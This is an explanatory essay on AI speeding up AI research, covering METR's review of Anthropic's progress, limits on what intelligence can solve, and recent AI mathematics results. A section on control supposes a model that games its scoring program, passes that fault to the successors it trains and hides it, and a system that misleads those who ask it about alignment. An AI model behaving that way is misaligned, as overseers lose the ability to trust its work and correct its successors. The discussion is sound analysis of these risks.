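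The share can also rise faster than Claude's ability. If many tasks are just short of moving from AL3 to AL4, a small improvement in reliability can move them all within months. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements, and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities.

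The announcement rests on OpenAI's own measurements, and the company's agents still need a lot of help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Such a system could still save a researcher a good deal of time, or very little if checking its work took most of the day, and OpenAI's definition does not distinguish between these cases.

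In an independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended in much the same way.

Using unpublished work was a good choice, because the agents could not have learned the answers from published papers. But two cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may judge an answer to their own question harshly when it comes from someone else. The result fits what many of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected, that carrying out research would be easier for AI than having good research ideas.

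### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A better measure of the speed-up is how fast the models themselves are improving, including unreleased ones. METR assessed this for Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

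Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what it could see. The data included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- past gains in algorithmic efficiency, both in pretraining and in reinforcement learning
- the amount of compute used for training
- headcount, and which staff the company credited with particular advances
- spending on running AI agents
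- surveys of staff and internal documents on what AI had contributed by itself.

Two of the Anthropic researchers who knew most about measuring acceleration met METR frequently and spent substantial time collecting data for it. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR could therefore analyse Anthropic's test results but not repeat the tests on those models.

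METR also disclosed that a member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without this conflict of interest reviewed that person's work.

### How firm is the figure of 1.9?

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

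METR's estimate of the speed-up is higher than the earlier figure of 1.7 times in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this is because METR included data from newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express names three of them, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended between July and October 2026.

Zvi argues that these internal models rule out the view that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The released models alone had left the question open. METR was more cautious, saying that the newer models made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump.

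METR dated each model by when it became available to most Anthropic employees, so that released and unreleased models could go on the same timeline. Employees may use a model well before the public gets it, so dating new models by internal use and old ones by public launch would make the latest progress look faster than it was.

A model's score is also uncertain. On the public index, for example, Epoch AI gives Claude 3 Opus 126.5, with an interval from 122.1 to 128.9. That interval is nearly seven points wide, while Claude Opus 4.8 and its predecessor differ by only one point. A trend through many models is more reliable than a comparison of two, but Anthropic has had only a year to produce models since the supposed change of pace.

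METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only this uncertainty in the scores, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Building such an index requires estimating how difficult the tests are as well as how capable the models are. METR found that different assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks gave estimates from 1.1, which would leave very little acceleration to explain, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

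Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4, below the confidence interval. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR did not establish which was right.

The benchmark evidence alone is therefore weaker support for a doubling than the figure of 1.9 suggests. METR also relied on interviews, internal metrics and other evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They said a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

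Before seeing the data, METR's team had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because diminishing returns and the need for ever more compute should have made it difficult. Zvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That METR changed its mind is some reason to think the unpublished evidence was strong, though it is no substitute for seeing the evidence.

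The estimate could be too high or too low. The AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, so the models may have improved less at other work. Many of the benchmarks are also close to saturation. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, an ordinary pace afterwards would look like an acceleration. But METR noted that the index had sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects, and that some growth rates had recently increased further.

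### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. That leaves improvements in methods, data and staff, along with the use of AI. One person at Anthropic told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

*Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic attributed the model's large improvement to human efforts rather than AI, but would not share the details. This is compatible with METR's view that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. By October 2026, however, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

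The 80 per cent is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the share. It is also a share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. The old pace can be set at 1 and the new one at 2. If AI causes 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The table gives the same calculation for other values in METR's range and for a share of 50 per cent.

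| New pace (old pace = 1) | AI's effect if it causes 80 per cent of the increase | AI's effect if it causes half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.23 times | 1.13 times |
| 2 | 1.67 times | 1.33 times |
| 3 | 2.14 times | 1.50 times |

AI could be speeding up Anthropic's progress by between 13 per cent and more than 100 per cent, and either would be consistent with METR's published judgements. The pace of that progress and its cause are both uncertain, and the uncertainty about the cause matters nearly as much.

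Most of the effect seems to come from AI assisting people. METR found that AI working entirely by itself could not yet produce major advances in the parts of model training that matter most. Researchers at Anthropic did describe "signs of life", early indications that such advances could come soon. METR's finding agrees with the R&D Automation Index, on which AI leads about a quarter of the work and does none of it fully autonomously.

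### What Anthropic had said in August

Anthropic had given a lower estimate less than three months earlier. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company said it had become less confident in this estimate because its most concrete tests of research ability had begun to saturate.

Anthropic also wrote a private version, which METR read. According to Brinsa, its central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from that version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than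 "less than two".

METR was right, because nobody can measure the speed-up accurately enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Saying it was below 2 gave readers a false sense of precision. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's broader judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside its main assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' assessment. In a comment that Zvi quotes, she wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration"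 threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

### The redactions and Anthropic's response

METR submitted an assessment of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, and METR could reveal that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed evidence that included key measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic gains and details of possible bottlenecks. METR said the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

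Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety research. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded the same day in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He thought publishing the causes of the speed-up would have revealed commercially sensitive information and shown other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

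This is a reasonable argument for withholding the details of a new training method. It is less convincing for summary figures, such as how much of the acceleration each stage of training accounts for, though even those might help a competitor decide what to investigate. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had commercial reasons to control what people learned about its research. Zvi wants Congress to obtain the full version and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena the company.

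McCandlish promised that in the following weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its rate of progress, including where it stood against the Responsible Scaling Policy. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that, under a separate arrangement, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, although Anthropic can redact customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of how its models work.

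### Would a doubled pace sustain itself?

Even if METR's figure is right, progress need not keep accelerating. The pace of AI progress has nearly doubled before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. A new training method can evidently produce a speed-up of this size even when AI does little of the research.

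Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several kinds of curve to past results and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fit. For three of the four measures of capability, two separate straight lines predicted best, which looks more like a change from one steady rate to another than a continuous acceleration.

The change at Anthropic might be similar. Imagine two companies whose index scores used to rise by 15 points a year. At the first, AI tools double the pace to 30 points a year, and it stays there. At the second, each improvement speeds up the next, so the pace rises steadily from 20 points a year to 40 over the first year. Both companies gain 30 points in that year, and noise in the scores might hide any difference between them. In the second year, the first company gains another 30 points, while the second gains 50 if its pace keeps rising as before.

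Figures for the whole industry can also mislead because the mix of companies changes. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the combined growth rate rose towards Anthropic's, as it would have even if neither company had sped up.

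METR also did not observe Anthropic with its outside inputs held constant, which a direct test of self-sustaining acceleration would require. It ruled out faster growth in training compute, but compute may have kept growing at a steady rate, which would still have contributed to progress. The figure of 1.9 measures a change in the pace of progress, so it does not show whether each index point adds the 15 per cent to research effort that Cunningham and colleagues' threshold requires.

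METR looked for reasons the acceleration might soon stop and found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would significantly slow progress in the next 12 months. From this and the absence of strongly diminishing returns, it concluded there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detailed information, and METR said it was not confident in this finding.

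## Why such a system is expected to solve hard problems

Faster AI research matters to people outside the AI companies mainly because of what better AI might do for them. Proponents of the singularity account expect self-improving AGI to solve many hard problems. They argue that many problems remain unsolved because too few people have the skill to work on them, and those people have too little time. Self-improving AGI, they say, would provide plenty of skilled thought at low cost.

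A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would, by definition, make discoveries that the best scientists miss. But we still don't know how many hard problems better thinking alone could solve.

Loosemore and Goertzel believe that a shortage of scientists is the main limit on research. Companies complain that research staff are expensive and hard to find, but not that nature is too slow. It would be an odd coincidence, they argue, if laboratories had run short of scientists and had also reached the highest possible speed for experiments. They conclude that more scientists would find quicker ways to experiment. They are probably right, but the coincidence is less odd than they suggest, because a laboratory moves money towards whatever is holding it back and so tends to run short of staff and equipment at the same time. Adding scientists who cost nothing would help a lot at first, then less and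 less.

MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* relies instead on the advantage of copying, since millions of uploads could work on separate scientific problems in parallel.

### Amodei's case for biology

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the argument in much more detail in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies run at 10 to 100 times human speed, forming what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

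Amodei does not think such a country would solve everything at once. He asks how much more a task yields when the people or machines doing it are more intelligent, which economists would call the marginal return to intelligence. He lists five things that could limit this return, just as a lack of planes limits what an air force gains from more pilots.

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
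- **Missing data.** Particle physicists already have plenty of theories, but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead.
- **Constraints from people.** Laws, habits and governments can slow a technology that works, as happened with nuclear power.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

He expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time. For instance, a better laboratory test might replace a slow animal experiment.

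His boldest prediction is about biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks more talent could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent, because the same few researchers often make several of them, usually without enormous budgets. Many are also made years after they become possible. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Researchers could also pursue many of these discoveries at once, since most don't depend on one another.

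A tenfold speed-up would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. Amodei thinks this could eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because too many experiments would have to succeed at the first attempt.

CRISPR is weaker evidence than Amodei suggests. Bacteria have thousands of odd features, and we know only in hindsight which one was worth studying. Biologists also spent some of those 25 years collecting the genome sequences that helped them work out what CRISPR did. But even if a cleverer reader of the literature had saved only ten years, similar savings across the whole field would be a large gain. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, and he describes his figures as guesses.

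### What limits different problems

The limits Amodei describes affect some problems much more than others. The table groups hard problems by the main obstacle to solving them, though many problems have more than one obstacle.

| Main obstacle | Examples | What more intelligence adds |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an argument or a proof | Open problems in mathematics | A great deal, because the work needs little except thought |
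| Getting results from the physical world | New medicines and materials | Better experiments and fewer of them, though some waiting remains |
| The complexity of the problem itself | Long-range forecasts, the worst cases of route planning | Good approximations, and ways to avoid needing an exact answer |
| Getting people to agree | Climate policy, war | Cheaper options and better proposals, which people may still reject |

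Mathematics is the most favourable case. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language, so an AI can make thousands of failed attempts and keep trying without waiting for anything outside the data centre. It might still fail, because the proof may be too long to find or may not exist.

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so more intelligence adds little to a forecast. If errors double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by about ten doublings, or 20 days. A millionfold improvement extends it by only about 40 days, and would require better instruments as well as better thinking. Often, though, people can solve a problem without the forecast. For example, engineers can design a bridge to survive storms without predicting when the storms will come.

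Amodei suspects that a national economy is partly chaotic too, so he doubts that AI could plan one centrally. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson suggested to him that large companies such as Walmart may now know enough about their customers to weaken this argument.

Climate policy is both a technical and a political problem. Amodei expects AI to make clean energy and carbon removal much cheaper, which would remove many of the objections to using them. Countries could then agree more easily, even if they were no more generous than before.

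War is harder, because each side can use AI against the other. Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy. He proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI, keep advanced chips from its rivals and offer the benefits to countries that join it. This is a plan for winning a conflict, but does little to settle the underlying dispute. A very intelligent mediator might find a bargain that both sides preferred to fighting, but each would still have to trust the other to keep it.

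### How much intelligence can speed up experimental science

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) turns Amodei's question into a model. (He is not the Charles Jones whose model of research appears above.) In his model, research consists of many tasks, some done by people and others by machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. Research output is a kind of average of the outputs of all the tasks, in which the slow tasks count most.

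Jones mostly uses the harmonic mean, the average that gives the overall speed of a journey when the traveller covers equal distances at different speeds. If a driver covers half the distance at 50 kilometres an hour and the other half almost instantly, the whole journey averages at most 100. He also assumes that machines now account for a third of research spending. If machines became infinitely good at all their tasks, then

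maximum speed-up = 1 / (⅔ × *ρ*)²

where *ρ* is the fraction of today's human research tasks that people still do.

| Share of today's human tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25 per cent | 4 times |
| 50 per cent | 9 times |
| 90 per cent | 225 times |

Amodei's tenfold speed-up would therefore require AI to take over slightly more than half of biologists' current tasks if its ability at them were infinite, and more if it were not. Jones calculates that if AI took over 80 per cent of human tasks, machines would have to become about ten times as productive as they are now. An AI that read the literature, designed experiments and analysed the results might manage that share. Progress could speed up enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thought.

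The figures in the table assume that microscopes become infinitely productive too, which favors AI. If AI improves only half of the machine tasks and people still do all of their own, the maximum speed-up is 1.44 times. The harmonic mean is also an uncertain choice. Jones bases it on a study he co-wrote of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, but that study measured the effect of changing the people on a team, and machines may behave differently.

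### How much sooner would a new drug arrive?

Drug development needs a lot of thought as well as slow experiments on people. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a company takes five years to find a promising drug and another eight to test it in people and get it approved, for a total of 13 years. If AI found the drug instantly and nothing else changed, the total would fall by 38 per cent, to eight years.

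Failures can matter more than the time spent on discovery. Suppose a company tests one candidate drug at a time, only one in ten works, and each failure takes four years of testing. On average, the company will have nine failures before its first success. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it.

| Change | Average wait for a drug that works |
|---|---|
| None | 94 years |
| Discovery takes no time | 44 years |
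| Half of all candidates work | 12 years |
| Trials and approval take one eighth as long | 1.5 years |

Real companies don't wait this long, because they test many candidates at once. If ten enter trials together, the chance that at least one works is about 65 per cent. But testing in parallel costs money, and most of the money is spent on drugs that fail. If half of all candidates worked, testing four would give a 94 per cent chance of at least one success. Predicting which drugs will work in people could therefore be worth much more than inventing candidates quickly.

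In the last row, a successful trial and its approval take one year, which is close to what Amodei thinks is possible for a drug that works very well. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. The number of patients required generally falls with the square of the effect, so a trial of a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many.

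Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators approved in nine months and which he thinks they could have approved in about two. But the pandemic was an unusually easy case, because infections were so common that researchers could soon see who was protected, and governments were willing to pay for speed. A drug that slows ageing is at the other extreme. Amodei concedes that scientists might double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years without being able to confirm it in that time. To know sooner, they would need a reliable early measure of ageing, such as a blood test, instead of waiting for people to grow old.

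Even a very successful drug may add only a little to the average lifespan, because people who survive one disease can still die of another. Jones similarly argues that a large gain in healthy life would require progress against cancer, heart disease, dementia and many other conditions.

### Kelly's charge of "thinkism"

In *Thinkism*, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, objects to the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that nobody could work out how a cell ages just by reading all the existing research and thinking about it, and that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations don't remove this difficulty, because someone has to check them against real cells, which live at their usual pace. In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly adds that persistence and imagination often matter more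 in science than a high IQ.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, offers two answers, one of which is that people often fail to use what they already know. It notes that the ancient Greeks and Romans had what they needed to make hot-air balloons, but the first historic flight came in 1783. A more intelligent mind might find many such overlooked ideas in today's data. This seems plausible, though a few examples picked in hindsight can't show how many such ideas there are.

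The other answer is that scientists could run experiments faster, run more of them in parallel, learn more from each one, or choose better ones. A cleverer researcher might need ten experiments where another needs a thousand. *Think Twice* estimates that innovation ran three to four times as fast as usual during the Second World War, producing radar, jet aircraft and nuclear weapons in six years. That estimate is subjective, and engineers had started work on radar and jet engines before the war. Still, the war suggests that peacetime research runs much slower than is physically possible.

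To illustrate thinkism, Kelly quoted a prediction that an AI would solve the protein-folding problem within hours. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, later did much of what that prediction described, which weakens his example. But AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades working out, so it also supports his point about data. Jones adds that AlphaFold alone has not sped up drug design very much, because predicting a protein's shape is only one of many steps.

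Kelly and Amodei disagree less than one might expect. Kelly hopes that AI will significantly speed up discovery, and Amodei accepts that some delays will remain however clever the AI is. Kelly's objection is strong against the idea that a superintelligence could cure ageing within days of its creation, but much weaker against the claim that medicine could advance several times as fast as it does now.

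### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

A solution also has to reach the people who need it. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that this will take a long time. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on their work, quotes their forecast that transformative effects "will be slow (on the timescale of decades)". They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and spreading those products, and each stage has its own speed limit.

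In slides for a talk, Narayanan reports that about 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. He estimates that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which is consistent with AI saving a quarter of the time on the work it is used for. These figures predate the coding agents of 2026, so the share of working hours spent using AI has probably risen.

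Narayanan compares AI with electricity in factories, where the full benefit came only after owners reorganised their buildings and their work. Slow adoption can also hold back invention. He argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, which requires people to use it. Self-driving cars took decades partly because they had to learn this way.

The objection is stronger for some problems than others. A proof solves a mathematical problem whether or not anyone uses it, and an AI company can use a new model in its own research immediately. Amodei argues that doctors and patients generally use effective drugs once they exist. He thinks that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, but only with a huge effort.

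It is also unclear how far the forecast applies to superintelligence. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, the two think that superintelligence as usually conceived is incoherent. They also say that their account of how people and AI will divide up work does not cover it.

Even slow adoption could eventually change the world a great deal. Jones considers a case, well short of a singularity, in which AI raises annual productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent. After 150 years, people would be nearly 50 times as well off as today, compared with about 15 times at the old rate.

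### Better AI research without better medicine

An intelligence explosion might also produce AI that is extremely good at the wrong things. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which narrow capability accelerates but broad capability does not, which is possible because only narrow capability feeds back into AI research.

Broad capability accelerates only if

total elasticity + superelasticity > 1

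The total elasticity is the strength of the feedback loops that improve algorithms. The superelasticity measures whether better algorithms are becoming more or less useful for broad tasks. It is negative when each further 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds less to broad capability than the last.

If the total elasticity is 1.2 and the superelasticity is −0.5, algorithmic progress accelerates because 1.2 is more than 1. After ten doublings of efficiency, algorithms improve four times as fast as at the start. Growth in broad capability slows because the sum of the two values is 0.7, and by the same point it has fallen to one eighth of its original rate, so hospitals would barely notice the explosion that an AI company would see.

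This could happen if AI ran short of data for practical work while it kept getting better at problems that a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues admit that their division is too neat, because an AI that excelled at easily checked work would also help with much of mathematics and most kinds of programming. Its skill might eventually spread to other tasks. Progress would still be very uneven, and the problems the AI solved might not be the ones people care about most.

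It is hard to say how likely this is. Biologists do much of their work on computers, and a program can check some of the answers. But finding out whether a medicine makes patients better requires testing it on them, which an algorithm can't do on its own.

### Why the benefits depend on control

A system that could cure diseases would be of little use if it pursued some other goal. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argue in *Intelligence Explosion* that an intelligence explosion would benefit humanity enormously if controlled, but could destroy everything we value if not. Good sets much the same condition when he says that the machine must be docile.

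Recursive self-improvement makes control harder because a fault in one system can pass to the next. A model may write the practice problems for its successor, grade the answers or choose the training method. If it has learned to satisfy a scoring program without doing the task, it may reward the same behaviour in the system it trains. The successor then has the same fault and is better able to hide it.

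Small risks also build up. If each new system has a 1 per cent chance of acquiring a serious, unnoticed fault that all later systems inherit, the chance that a fault is present is about 10 per cent after 10 generations and 63 per cent after 100. People might find and remove the fault, especially if they kept older systems for comparison. But a faulty system that helped check its successors would make the fault harder to find, and short generation times would leave people little time to look.

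A system without any such fault could still do great harm, because the knowledge needed to cure a disease overlaps with the knowledge needed to cause one. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* discusses the dangers of powerful AI, using the same definition as his earlier discussion of its benefits. If the system obeys its owner, the outcome depends on who the owner is and what they want.

### Could AI solve the control problem too?

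Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people should prepare now for the many developments that an intelligence explosion would bring, as well as working on alignment, the task of making an AI pursue the goals that people intend. It disagrees with a common view that everything depends on alignment. In that view, people will lose power permanently if they fail at alignment, but can use AI to solve their other problems if they succeed.

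Even if a superintelligence can solve hard problems, relying on it to solve alignment seems circular. People could trust its advice on how to control it only if they already knew that it wasn't trying to mislead them, which is what they wanted its help to ensure.

The reasoning isn't completely circular, though. People can often check an answer they couldn't have found themselves, such as a long mathematical proof. They could also start with an AI too weak to be dangerous, use it to help make the next one safe, and repeat the process. This requires each system to become good enough at safety research before it becomes too capable to supervise, and faults in one system could be passed on to the next.

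How well such a system could solve alignment depends on what limits alignment research. Some of the research is mathematics, although the Löbian obstacle shows how hard it is to prove that a successor is trustworthy. Much of it is experiments on AI models, which are quick compared with clinical trials. But a training method can pass every test on today's systems and still fail on a more capable one, and nobody can test it on the more capable system until that system exists. People also have to agree on whose goals an AI should pursue.

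The narrow explosion that Cunningham and colleagues describe would be especially dangerous here. A laboratory can measure whether a new algorithm saves compute, but it has no comparable test of whether a system will remain honest when it is much more capable. AI could then improve faster at making powerful successors than at making safe ones.

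## What hard problems AI has solved so far

Nearly all the famous problems that AI had reportedly solved by late November 2026 were mathematical. The most famous of these claims were less than three months old, and mathematicians were still deciding which to believe.

### Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of mathematical problems, some easy and some central to whole subfields. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of them, and AI companies have used it to test their systems since 2025.

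In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI manager, wrongly announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had only found existing papers that Bloom had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports. Bloom's site lists a problem as "open" if he doesn't know of a solution, even if one exists.

The next claim held up better. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit-distance conjecture, Erdős's 1946 guess about how many pairs of points in a plane can be one unit apart. According to Knowledge Hub Media's *OpenAI Just Solved a Problem That Stumped Mathematicians for 80 Years* (2026), the mathematicians who checked the proof included several who had criticised the earlier claim.

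In August, OpenAI published ten more results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that each solves a long-standing problem or makes substantial progress on it. All ten came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* reports that generating all ten solutions cost about $2,000.

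That figure excludes failures. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged unsuccessful attempts on other major problems, but the company did not disclose their number or cost.

### What a solution costs when failures count

Epoch AI designed a benchmark that does count them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 problems that Bloom chose as the most interesting and difficult on his list, all unsolved in August 2026. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a $300 budget, 72 hours of working time and no internet access. It must produce a proof or disproof in Lean.

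Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives results for five models. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Astra's whole run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution.

Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five problems.

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
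|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Successful attempts accounted for less than $5,400 of the total. Astra solved two of the problems on every attempt, but made 172 attempts on the problems it never solved. Its success therefore seems to depend much more on the problem than on luck, so simply repeating the attempts may not help much.

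The same system looks far better on an ordinary test. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with known answers. When the test appeared in July 2025, with a slightly different set of problems, the best score was about 5 per cent. Epoch AI now considers the test saturated.

The benchmark of open problems may understate what Astra can do, because a correct idea scores nothing until the model has written it in Lean. The written disproof of the unit-distance conjecture was 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines because it had to include a proof of a deep result that Lean's library lacked.

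Astra's score was also soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems between them. A newer OpenAI model, running without the benchmark's spending limits, produced many of the solutions.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's laws of motion to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether, under these equations, the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow could become infinite in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

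OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. The solution it describes is a spinning vortex that spirals inwards and becomes longer and thinner as it speeds up. Its energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks. For example, if a ball of fluid halves in width while its speed doubles, each unit of volume has four times the energy, but only an eighth of the volume is left, so the total energy halves.

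The company used an unreleased model that it calls significantly more capable than Astra. People steered the work at several points.

1. Staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the official problem, some asking for a proof that flows stay smooth and others for a disproof.
2. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on an easier problem, a fluid with no viscosity, and found a breakdown there.
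3. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the easier result as a starting point.
4. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the answer 88 hours after the first agents had started. Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

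Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. This is the advantage of copying that Sotala described, though nobody knows whether 1,000 agents would have been enough.

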